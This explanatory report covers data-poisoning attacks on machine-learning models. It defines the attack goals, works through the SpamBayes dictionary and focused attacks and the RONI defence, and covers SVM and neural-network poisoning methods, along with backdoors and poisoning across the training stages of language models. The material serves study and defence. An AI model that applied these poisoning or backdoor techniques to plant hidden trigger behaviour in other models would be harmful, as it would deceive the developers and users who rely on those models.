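# What Data Poisoners Want: Attack Goals from Lower Accuracy to Changed Behaviour

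## What data poisoning is and how an attacker's goal is described

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model serves the attacker's purpose. The attacker does not need to alter the model directly, because the developer collects the poisoned data and trains on it without knowing that it has been altered. Poisoning differs from evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input, such as a doctored photograph or a misspelt spam message, to fool a model that is already trained and in use.

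Data poisoners have different goals. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes several real-world incidents. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to retrain its spam filter so that their other mail would get through. Somebody also submitted variants of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that pools suspicious files, which caused that family to be misclassified. Outsiders could poison these systems because each kept learning from new submissions. The attack on Tay made the chatbot unfit to keep online, whereas the Gmail attackers wanted a spam filter that still worked except on their own mail.

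### Why whoever supplies the data can influence the model

A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, which researchers usually write as θ. Take a classifier that receives photographs of road signs and names the sign. Its developer gathers photographs with correct labels and chooses a loss, a number that is large when the classifier's answer is far from the label and small when it is close. Training is the search for parameters that make the loss small over all the examples. In practice the training program takes the examples in batches and shifts the parameters slightly after each batch. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write one such step as

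$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \frac{\alpha^{(t)}}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x,\theta^{(t-1)}),\,y\big)$$

Here B is the batch, x a photograph, y its label, θ the parameters, f(x,θ) the classifier's output, ℒ the loss and α the step size. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which the loss on an example rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters towards values for which the classifier outputs y given x.

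Every example in the sum carries the same weight, whoever supplied it, so someone who contributes one photograph in a hundred contributes roughly one push in a hundred. This often has a negligible effect when plenty of honest examples bear on the same point, as when thousands of correctly labelled stop signs outweigh a handful of mislabelled ones. But if no honest photograph shows a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it, the poisoner's photographs are the only evidence about yellow stickers. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that deep neural networks also have enough capacity to memorise such oddities without getting noticeably worse at everything else.

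Vassilev and colleagues say poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. But they also describe a fairly cheap way for an outsider to get it. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the content they serve.

### The general form of an attack

A poisoning attack is an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem inside it. Write D for the clean data, P for the poison, and 𝒫 for the set of poisons that the attacker is able to supply. Then the attacker's problem is

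$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \; J\big(\theta^*(P)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(P)\in\arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(D\cup P,\,\theta)$$

The lower level, on the right, is the developer's ordinary training, which produces parameters θ* from the clean data plus the poison. The upper level is the attacker's choice of P. The function J measures how well the trained model serves the attacker, who can influence θ only through the data.

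The formula simplifies training, which rarely ends at an exact minimum and whose result depends on the random starting point and the order of the examples. Sosnin and colleagues therefore write θ = M(D), where M is the actual training procedure with both of those fixed. They also let the attacker change up to n existing examples instead of adding new ones. Further limits on 𝒫 give familiar special cases. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker may change only the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker may change only the inputs, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice.

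The formula is nearly useless for computing attacks on large models, because judging a single candidate P means training a model on it. Sosnin and colleagues solve the problem exactly, but only for small linear models. Practical attackers instead optimise the poison against a stand-in model of their own, or use a fixed pattern that needs no optimising. The formula is still useful as a definition because it separates what the attacker can do (𝒫) from what the attacker wants (J). Two poisoners with the same budget and the same access to the same dataset may have entirely different goals, which the formula represents as different choices of J.

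### Three questions about a goal

Writing out J is precise but awkward in conversation, so researchers more often describe an attacker's goal by answering a few questions about it. This practice goes back to a taxonomy that a Berkeley group developed between 2006 and 2010. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, gives a widely used later version.

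An attacker's goal can be described by the property of the system that the attack violates. An attack on *integrity* gets something past the system without disrupting its normal operation. An attack on *availability* disrupts normal operation for legitimate users. An attack on *privacy* extracts information about the system, its users or its data. Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on privacy and left that category out of their overview chart, but by 2025 Vassilev and colleagues listed backdoor poisoning among the ways to compromise the privacy of generative systems. They also added a fourth category for these systems, misuse, in which the attacker wants to get round the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs.

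An attack may also affect either a specific set of inputs that the attacker has picked out or any input at all. The attacker may want a particular wrong output or accept any wrong output. These two choices can vary separately. For example, two attackers may both be indiscriminate about inputs and want every road sign misread, but one may accept any misreading while the other wants every sign read as a speed limit.

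The scheme suits classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. It fits less well for models that generate text, where an attacker might want the model to mention a brand name.

### Four goals for one road-sign classifier

Cinà and colleagues illustrate the main attacks with a classifier that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs, and the same example works for writing out four versions of J. Let V be a set of clean test photographs, and let err(S) be the share of photographs in a set S that the trained classifier gets wrong.

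In an *availability attack* the attacker wants errors on inputs in general:

$$J = \mathrm{err}(V)$$

In a *targeted attack* the attacker has one photograph in mind, or a few. Call it x₀, a picture of the stop sign at a certain junction. The attacker wants the classifier to read it as a speed limit and to go on reading other signs correctly:

$$J = \mathbf{1}[f(x_0,\theta)=\text{speed limit}] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{err}(V)$$

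The bracketed term is 1 if the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants and 0 if not, and λ is the weight the attacker puts on leaving everything else intact. The survey's formula adds two losses with equal weight instead of trading off two shares, mostly for convenience, since a loss changes smoothly with θ and a share changes in jumps. The attacker alters only the training data, not x₀.

A *subpopulation attack* has a group as its object, for example stop signs in snow. With G for the members of that group in V,

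$$J = \mathrm{err}(G) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{err}(V\setminus G)$$

Cinà and colleagues treat this as a generalisation of a targeted attack, but it is more ambitious. A poisoner who targets a single photograph can tailor the poison to it, whereas errors on stop signs in snow have to carry over to photographs the poisoner has never seen.

In a *backdoor attack* the attacker teaches the classifier to respond to a trigger t, such as a yellow sticker. If x⊕t is the photograph x with the sticker added,

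$$J = \big(\text{share of stop signs } x \text{ with } f(x\oplus t,\theta)=\text{speed limit}\big) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{err}(V)$$

The attacker can now choose the victim after training, since any stop sign can be the target, but somebody also has to put the sticker on the sign. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

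Every attacker's objective except the availability attacker's includes the term −λ err. The other attackers want the model to work well, because a developer who sees poor test results will not deploy it. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability attacks usually show up in standard performance figures, while *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) warns that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor.

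The developer's training also works directly against an availability attack, because training lowers the error on clean examples and this J rewards raising the error on the same kind of examples. Cinà and colleagues describe the two levels of the problem as having conflicting objectives. In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Yu and Sakuma (2025) hypothesize that this conflict is why many attacks with imperceptible changes lose their force once the developer mixes in some clean data. A backdoor attack conflicts much less with training, since a classifier can be right about ordinary signs and wrong about signs with stickers.

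### How researchers measure an attack

The *poison budget* is how much of the training data the attacker controls. It can be stated as a *poison rate*, the share of the training set that is poisoned, or as a *poison count*, the number of poisoned examples. A hundred poisoned examples make up 1% of a dataset of 10,000 but 0.001% of a dataset of ten million, so an attack can look large by one measure and tiny by the other. Cinà and colleagues, who deal mainly with image classifiers, grade attacks by rate and treat anything up to 10% as small. Controlling 10% of the text on the public web would be unrealistic for any attacker, and researchers working on language models increasingly report the count.

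*Clean accuracy* is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model gets right. An availability attacker succeeds by lowering it. For attackers with other goals, a drop in clean accuracy is *collateral damage*, a loss of performance on inputs that they did not mean to affect.

The *attack success rate* is the share of relevant test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If a backdoor makes a classifier read signs as speed limits, for example, the test should leave out real speed limit signs, because correct answers on those would count as successes. A targeted attack on a single photograph has only one test input, so experimenters repeat the whole attack with different targets and report how often it worked. An unpoisoned model also misreads some signs, so either figure means little without the same figure for an unpoisoned model.

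### Where poison can enter a language model

A road-sign classifier may go through one round of training, but a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, goes through several, with different people supplying the data each time. Vassilev and colleagues describe the sequence OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) over a very large quantity of raw internet text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns from a much smaller set of good assistant responses to prompts. In *preference training*, people judge which of several answers is better, and developers fit a second model to those judgments, then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the second model. The last two stages together are called *post-training*.

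An attacker can poison pretraining data through public web pages. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and preference data may come from many human raters. The two-level form still applies, with θ as the result of the last training stage. An attacker who poisons pretraining data is therefore at a disadvantage, because the effect has to survive the developer's later training on clean data.

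"Fine-tuning" also has an older meaning. In the image research that Cinà and colleagues survey, it often means keeping most of a pretrained network fixed and training only a new final classifier.

### Words with more than one meaning

Much of the vocabulary for describing poisoning attacks comes from image classification, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) attributes confusion in comparing attacks to inconsistent use of these terms. Some researchers use "poisoning" only for changes to training data, while others include direct tampering with the model's parameters or training procedure, which the review calls model poisoning.

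"Targeted" is the most confusing term because it has two senses. In the narrow sense, it refers to attacks on one or a few chosen inputs that the attacker leaves unmodified, and backdoors are a separate class. In the loose sense, it means only that the attacker has something specific in mind, which is true of every backdoor. The August 2026 survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* uses the loose sense when it describes backdoors as inducing "targeted misbehavior". Vassilev and colleagues define targeted poisoning in their glossary by a small number of targeted samples, but their chapter on generative models gives an attack set off by a trigger phrase as an example. Zhao and colleagues also classify subpopulation attacks as "targeted". The narrow sense is more useful because it distinguishes attackers who must tamper with the input later from those who need not,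 so this report uses only that sense from here on.

Most authors, including Zhao and colleagues, use "untargeted", "indiscriminate" and "availability" interchangeably, but Yu and Sakuma distinguish the last two. They call an attack indiscriminate if the attacker may add new examples or change existing ones without limit, which works at a lower poison rate but leaves visibly damaged data. They reserve "availability attack" for imperceptible changes to existing examples, traditionally to every one of them. The attacker in this second case is typically a data owner who wants to make published images useless to anyone who trains on them without permission. The claim that "availability attacks require poisoning the whole dataset" may therefore be fair for research that uses this narrower meaning but false for research that uses the broader one. The broader meaning is more common, so readers can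 assume it unless an author says otherwise.

The term "denial of service" has drifted furthest from its original meaning. In computer security, it means cutting legitimate users off from a service, and Cinà and colleagues use it in a similar sense to define an availability violation. They also mention "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slow to answer instead of wrong. Sosnin and colleagues use the term for attacks that prevent the model from converging, that is, from settling on parameters that fit the training set. Zhao and colleagues apply it to label flipping because the victim finds out only after using computing resources on training. In work on language models, it has come to mean making the model give answers that are gibberish or excessively long. These attacks often work only when a trigger is present, so the service may still work normally for nearly everyone.

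## SpamBayes, 2008: a useless spam filter and one blocked message

SpamBayes is a free spam filter that learns from mail people have already sorted. In April 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published two ways to poison it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. One attack makes the filter block so much wanted mail that people stop using it. A spammer would gain from this, because a victim who switches off the filter sees all the spam. The other attack blocks one expected message, such as a rival company's bid for a contract, and leaves the filter working. Both attackers send the victim spam padded with innocent words, and they differ mainly in which words they choose.

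Critics of statistical filters had suspected something like this for years. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) still treated it as an open question. He reported a claim by Postini, a mail-filtering vendor, that innocent words in spam could lead a filter to block legitimate mail once users had corrected its mistakes. The Berkeley group tested the idea on a real filter with over 700,000 downloads.

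### How the filter scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives each one a score from 0 (typical of wanted mail) to 1 (typical of spam). Gary Robinson explained most of the method in Linux Journal's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, building on an earlier proposal by the programmer Paul Graham. Suppose the training mail contains N_S spam messages and N_H wanted ones (researchers call wanted mail "ham"), and that N_S(w) and N_H(w) of these contain the word w. The raw score is

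$$P(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

A word's score is the share of spam that contains it, divided by the sum of that share and the share of wanted mail that contains it. A word found in 1% of spam and 10% of wanted mail scores 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09.

A raw score based on two or three messages is unreliable, so the filter mixes it with a prior guess x:

$$f(w)=\frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x+\frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P(w)$$

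N(w) is the number of training messages containing the word, and s sets how much weight the guess gets. The more often the word has appeared, the less the guess matters.

To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It then combines the scores with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool several independent significance tests:

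$$H=1-\chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \log f(w)\Big),\qquad I=\frac{1+H-S}{2}$$

Here n is the number of words used, and χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. H is near 1 when the word scores are high. S has the same formula with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w), so it is near 1 when the scores are low. The filter labels a message as wanted if I is at most 0.15, as spam if I is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. If a message has ten words that score 0.95 and ten that score 0.05, H and S are equal, so I is 0.5 and the filter labels it "unsure".

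### What a hundred attack messages do to a word

Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers, and that the filter learns every attack message as spam. The attacker can easily get the messages labelled as spam because they really are spam. If an organisation retrains its filter every week on all incoming mail, the filter will learn from them automatically, and a user who sorts mail by hand will mark them as spam too. The group leaves aside the possibility of somebody inspecting the training mail and removing suspicious messages.

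Ignoring the prior guess, suppose a word appears in 500 of an inbox's 5,000 wanted messages and 50 of its 5,000 spam messages, which gives it a score of about 0.09. If the attacker sends 100 messages containing the word, it will be in 150 of 5,100 spam messages, or 2.9%, and still in 10% of wanted mail. Its score rises to about 0.23, which still counts as evidence that a message is wanted.

Another word, perhaps a surname, appears in 5 wanted messages and no spam, so it scores 0. After the same 100 attack messages, it appears in 2.0% of spam and 0.1% of wanted mail, so its score rises to about 0.95. Ten attack messages would have raised its score to 0.67, but the common word's score only to 0.11.

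The scores of rare words change most because the filter scores each word using only the messages that contain it. The attacker supplied about 1% of the messages in the inbox but 100 of the 105 that contain the surname. The prior guess does little to prevent this, because N(w) counts the attacker's messages as evidence along with the honest ones. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, for example, the surname's score still rises from 0.08 to 0.95.

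An attacker who poisons nearly all rare words will affect most mail. Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next message, but a typical message contains several rare words, as Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper that shares its title with the later NIST taxonomy.

### The dictionary attack

The group writes the attacker's problem as a choice of attack message a that maximises the expected spam score of the victim's next wanted message m:

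$$\max_a\; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim p}\big[I_a(m)\big]$$

The distribution p represents what the attacker knows about the words in that message. Adding a word to the attack does not lower the score of any word already in it, and the message score I never falls when a word's score rises. The only drawback of adding more words is therefore a larger message. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word, which in practice can be approximated with a dictionary.

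Nelson and colleagues tested this on the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails whose wanted mail comes largely from the energy company Enron. They drew inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and measured errors on wanted messages held back from training. They compared three word lists: an English dictionary of 98,568 words, the 90,000 most common words in a set of Usenet posts, and an idealised list of every token.

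With 101 attack messages, 1% of the inbox, the Usenet attack caused the filter to misclassify 36% of wanted mail. The idealised attack soon blocked all of it. The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it contained slang and common misspellings, which people also use in real email. The attacks barely changed how the filter classified spam.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, later repeated the attacks on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, where 1% meant only about ten attack messages. The filter delivered 97% of wanted mail without an attack, 66% with the English dictionary, 47% with the Usenet list and 4.6% with every token. Barreno's earlier account of the same research, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), reported that the size of the training set made little difference at a given percentage, though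 this is not true of every later attack. For SpamBayes, it follows from the scoring rule, because ten times as much honest mail contains each word about ten times as often, and the attacker then needs ten times as many messages to outweigh it.

The 1% figure understates the attack's size. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, which implies roughly three times as many at 1%. Anyone who checked message lengths would also easily notice messages of 90,000 words. The result shows that a filter that counts each word at most once per message is vulnerable to very long messages, but it is poor evidence that an attacker could ruin a filter with a small amount of text.

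### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block one message needs only the words in that message. A contractor trying to stop a rival's bid could send spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees, perhaps with phrases from a standard bid template. In the formula, p is now concentrated on one message, so words outside it don't help the attacker. The attack messages can be much shorter, and most of the victim's other mail still gets through.

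The attacker will rarely know the whole message, so the researchers simulated guessing. In the 2010 experiments they attacked 35 target messages, again with 1% of an inbox of about 1,000, and varied the share of the target's words that the attacker guessed correctly:

| Words guessed | Target delivered | Target marked unsure | Target blocked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
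| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who guesses only some of the target's words can still be effective, because the spam scores of guessed words rise much more than those of the other words fall. In the example above, the common word's score would fall only from 0.091 to 0.089 if the attacker left it out. But when the attacker guesses half the words, the target is usually classified as "unsure", probably because it now contains strong evidence of both spam and legitimate mail.

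Whether "unsure" counts as success depends on the attacker's goal. Nelson and colleagues consider it nearly as bad for the user as a blocked message. This is fair for the dictionary attack, which succeeds by wasting people's time, but less convincing for the focused attack. Some mail programs leave unsure messages in the inbox and others put them in a separate folder that people check now and then, so the victim may well still find the rival's bid. If only blocked messages count as successes, an attacker who guesses half the words fails about three times in four.

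The group's figures for this attack also vary. The original experiments used 20 targets and an inbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words guessed, the classification changed for 60% of targets. (The paper gives 300 as 16% of the training mail, but it is 6% of 5,000.) With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time, whereas Barreno reports nearly 100% for the same numbers. The higher figure is probably more reliable, because he averaged over 200 runs and the 2010 results are close to his.

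### Two defences

The group's more successful defence is Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before the filter learns from a new message, RONI trains two small filters, one with the message and one without it, and compares their accuracy on labelled mail. If the message substantially lowers accuracy, RONI leaves it out of the training data.

In the first test, each small filter learned from 20 messages and then classified 50, and the researchers averaged the results over five samples. Each dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly delivered messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A simple cut-off between those figures caught all the attack messages and no ordinary ones. In the larger 2010 test, RONI again caught every dictionary attack and restored delivery of wanted mail to 95%. It also rejected about 3% of ordinary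 training mail and made training roughly a hundred times slower. Barreno and colleagues add that it might reject new kinds of spam, which a filter needs to learn from.

RONI did little against the focused attack. It removed only 7% of attack messages when the attacker had guessed 10% of the words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. In the latter case, the filter still delivered only 21% of the target messages. RONI tests for a loss of accuracy on a sample of existing mail, which is what a dictionary attack is meant to cause. A focused attacker wants the filter to misclassify a message that has not arrived yet, and the sample may contain nothing like it.

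The other defence adjusts the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9. The dictionary attack raises the scores of both wanted mail and spam, so wanted mail may still score lower than spam, and new thresholds could separate the two. Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half the mail and used the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter then never classified wanted mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the inbox. Users would have to sort the spam themselves, as they would with no filter.

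### What "integrity" and "availability" first meant

The Berkeley researchers chose these attacks using a taxonomy they had begun to develop in Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* It classifies attacks in three independent ways. One is by whether the attack influences the training data (*causative*) or only probes or evades a trained system (*exploratory*). Later researchers generally say "poisoning" where the group said "causative"; *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* uses both words.

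The taxonomy also separates the kind of error from its scope. In the 2010 version, an *integrity* attack lets harmful items through and an *availability* attack blocks harmless ones. Either can be *targeted* at a particular item or *indiscriminate* across a broad class. For poisoning a spam filter, this gives four goals:

| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: the filter blocks wanted mail |
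|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | Train the filter to accept one particular spam message | Focused attack |
| **Indiscriminate** | Train the filter to accept any one of several spam messages | Dictionary attack |

An integrity attacker might plan to advertise watches with the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first send harmless mail reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are almost the same to a filter that uses only single words. The attack works only if the filter learns the earlier message as wanted mail, and Huang and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect users of a personal filter to mislabel spam like this. Such mislabelling is more plausible where many strangers train one filter, as in the attack on Gmail.

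The meaning of "availability" was unsettled from the start. In 2006 an availability attack was one that caused so many errors of both kinds that the system became unusable, which hardly fits the focused attack. By 2008 it was one that blocked wanted items. In 2011 Huang and colleagues gave both definitions on the same page and added privacy as a third kind of violation.

Later authors changed the meaning further. The 2010 definitions depend on the direction of the error, which makes sense for a filter that separates good items from bad ones but not for a classifier of road signs. Cinà and colleagues' test is whether the system still operates normally, which applies to both. Most authors now use "availability" only for indiscriminate attacks, so the focused attack, which its inventors called a targeted availability attack, would now be called a targeted attack. On Cinà and colleagues' definitions,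 it is closer to an integrity violation, because the filter still works for the rest of the victim's mail.

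## Lowering a model's accuracy everywhere

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed little calculation, because adding another word to an attack message could only help the attacker. With most classifiers, a mislabelled example may raise the error rate, lower it or make no difference, depending on the clean data around it, so an attacker who can add only a few examples has to work out which ones do the most damage. Researchers have known how to do this for simple classifiers since 2012, but neural networks have proved much harder to degrade with a small share of poison. The largest drops in accuracy come from data owners who alter nearly every image in a dataset to stop other people from training on it.

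### One poison image against a support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes by a boundary, with as wide a margin as possible between the boundary and the training examples. It classifies an input x by the sign of

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x_i,x)+b$$

where y_i is the label of training example x_i (+1 or −1), K measures how similar two inputs are, and b is an offset. Training sets b and the weights α_i. An example that lies clear of the margin on the correct side gets a weight of zero. One exactly on the edge of the margin, where y_i f(x_i) = 1, gets a weight between zero and a fixed maximum, and one inside the margin or on the wrong side gets the maximum.

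In 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson (who had also worked on the SpamBayes attacks) and Pavel Laskov described in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* how to find a single damaging example. The attacker adds one example x_c with a label of the attacker's choice and measures the SVM's loss on a separate validation set:

$$L(x_c)=\sum_k \max\big(0,\;1-y_k f(x_k)\big)$$

The attacker then moves x_c a small step in the direction that raises L fastest, retrains the SVM and repeats. To find that direction, the attacker computes the gradient of L with respect to each pixel u of x_c. This gradient is awkward to compute because changing a pixel affects L partly through training, which may change b and many of the weights at once.

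The solution is to use conditions that every trained SVM meets. Examples on the edge of the margin satisfy y_i f(x_i) = 1, and the sum of α_i y_i over the whole training set is zero. If x_c moves very slightly, both conditions must still hold after retraining, so the changes in b and α have to offset the change that x_c causes. Differentiating the conditions gives a set of linear equations:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&y_s^\top\\ y_s&Q_{ss}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial b/\partial u\\ \partial\alpha_s/\partial u\end{bmatrix}=-\begin{bmatrix}0\\ \partial Q_{sc}/\partial u\end{bmatrix}\alpha_c$$

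The subscript s stands for the examples on the edge of the margin and c for the poison, and Q_ij is shorthand for y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j). Solving the equations gives the response of b and α to a change in the pixel, without any retraining. The gradient of L then follows from the chain rule, as a sum over the validation examples with non-zero loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=-\sum_{k}\Big(y_k\frac{\partial b}{\partial u}+\alpha_c\,\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial u}+Q_{ks}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial u}\Big)$$

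The terms in brackets come from the new offset, the new position of the poison and the new weights of the margin examples. The equations hold only while no example moves on or off the edge of the margin, so the steps have to be small. If the poison moves to a point where its weight α_c is zero, the gradient becomes zero and the attack stops.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with SVMs that distinguished 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each SVM learned from only 100 images. The poison started as a real image with the wrong label, such as a 7 labelled as a 1. Over many gradient steps, the lower part of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. In the runs that the paper illustrates, one poison image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The 2–5% already includes the effect of the mislabelled image before optimisation, so the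 rise came from the gradient steps.

The attacker in this experiment knew the training data and chose the poison's label. The paper acknowledges that the second assumption fails when trusted people do the labelling. The size of the training set matters even more. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) repeated the attack on 1s and 7s with the poison fixed at 3% of the training set, and the attack did less damage as the training set grew. In the SpamBayes attack, by contrast, the damage depended on the percentage of poison and hardly at all on the size of the inbox. The 2012 result therefore shows that a carefully chosen example can do far more damage than a random one, but it doesn't suggest that one image could do much to a dataset of realistic size.

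### Why some datasets resist

The damage also depends heavily on the dataset. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four more recent attacks against undefended linear SVMs, adding 3% poison each time. The four attacks mostly did about equally well on any given dataset. The best of them added less than 4 percentage points of error when the SVM had to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 or 6 and 9, about 9 points for photographs of dogs and fish, and over 30 points for the Enron emails.

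Suya and colleagues explain this by noting that a linear classifier reduces each input to a single number, so the data can be laid out along a line. Three quantities matter: how far apart the two classes are on the line, how spread out each class is, and how far along the line the attacker may place poison. If the classes are compact and far apart, the boundary can move a long way before it crosses many honest examples. The permitted range matters because, under the usual SVM loss, a misclassified example with extreme values pulls harder on the boundary than one with moderate values. Image pixels have a fixed minimum and maximum, which limits the pull of any one image.

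They proved that well-separated, compact classes and a small permitted range protect a linear classifier when the data follow Gaussian distributions, and derived upper limits on the damage for other distributions. On the real datasets, these quantities largely explained the differences, but the error rate before poisoning did not. For example, removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary made classification easier, but the attacks still raised the error rate by over 30 percentage points.

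Developers can therefore reduce the harm from poisoning by discarding extreme examples, which limits how extreme the attacker's examples can be, or by choosing features that separate the classes better. The finding also suggests that email is unusually easy to poison, so it was somewhat unlucky for researchers that spam filtering came first.

### Neural networks and a few per cent of poison

The attacks on linear models had almost no effect on neural networks. Lu and colleagues tested several on the full MNIST dataset, with 3% poison, against a small convolutional network that was 99.13% accurate without it. Flipping labels lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. An attack that maximises the developer's training loss, instead of the loss on validation images, raised accuracy by 0.42 points. Another lowered it by 0.09 points but took 2,153 hours of computing because it optimised the poison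 images one at a time.

Their own attack, called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), extends the idea behind the SVM calculation. At the end of training, the gradient of the developer's loss ℒ with respect to the parameters θ is zero. If it has to stay zero while the poison P changes slightly, one can work out how θ must change, and from that how the attacker's objective J (here the loss on validation images) changes:

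$$\frac{dJ}{dP}=-\,\nabla^2_{P\theta}\mathcal{L}\;\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta J$$

The matrix in the middle has a row and a column for every parameter, so inverting it directly is infeasible for a large network. TGDA approximates the product instead, and it alternates between improving the poison and training the network. It also trains a second network to turn clean images into poison while keeping their labels correct, so it can produce thousands of poison images at once.

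With 3% poison, TGDA lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 1.11 points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it lowered the accuracy of a deeper network, ResNet-18, by 5.54 points, but this took 162 hours on eight processors. The attacker also needs to know what kind of model the developer will use. Poison that TGDA optimised against a linear model lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points.

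One possible explanation for these small losses is that attackers had not yet found good poison. Another is that good poison does not exist in such small amounts. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found some truth in both. They began by changing a network's parameters directly, without any training, and found inaccurate models that were no further from the original than TGDA's poisoned ones. They then looked for poison that would make ordinary training arrive at one of these inaccurate models. Training can settle at parameters θ only if the gradients from clean and poisoned data cancel there:

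$$g(\text{clean})+\varepsilon\, g(\text{poison})=0$$

Here g is the average gradient of the loss at θ, and ε is the number of poison examples per clean one. Their attack, gradient cancelling, adjusts the poison to bring the left-hand side as close to zero as it can. This is much easier than TGDA's problem because θ stays fixed. It produced far larger losses, shown here in percentage points:

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | TGDA, ε = 3% | Gradient cancelling, ε = 3% | Gradient cancelling, ε = 10% | Gradient cancelling, ε = 100% |
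|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

An ε of 100% means there are as many poison images as clean ones. The accuracy losses level off partly because the models the attack was aiming for were only 22 to 25 points less accurate than the originals.

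The cancelling condition also explains why a small amount of poison may not be enough. In logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, let t = yθ·x, which is positive when the model classifies an example correctly and large when it does so confidently. The component of that example's gradient along θ is −t/(1+eᵗ). For an example that the model gets wrong, this is positive and can be as large as you like. For an example that the model gets right, it is negative but never below about −0.28, because the gradient fades as the model becomes confident. Clean examples that a bad model misclassifies therefore push strongly against it, while each poison example can push back only weakly. Taking the component of the whole equation along θ gives

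$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{\theta\cdot g(\text{clean})}{0.28}$$

If every clean example had t = −0.5, a fairly mild error, the numerator would be 0.31 and the attacker would need about 1.1 poison examples for every clean one. For the target networks in the table, Lu and colleagues estimated thresholds of 0.98 to 1.29.

This limit applies to reaching one particular set of parameters exactly. Another bad model might need less poison, and an attack that falls short of its target can still do harm. With only 3% poison, gradient cancelling achieved 40–60% of its target accuracy loss. So part of the apparent robustness of neural networks in 2022 was due to weak attacks.

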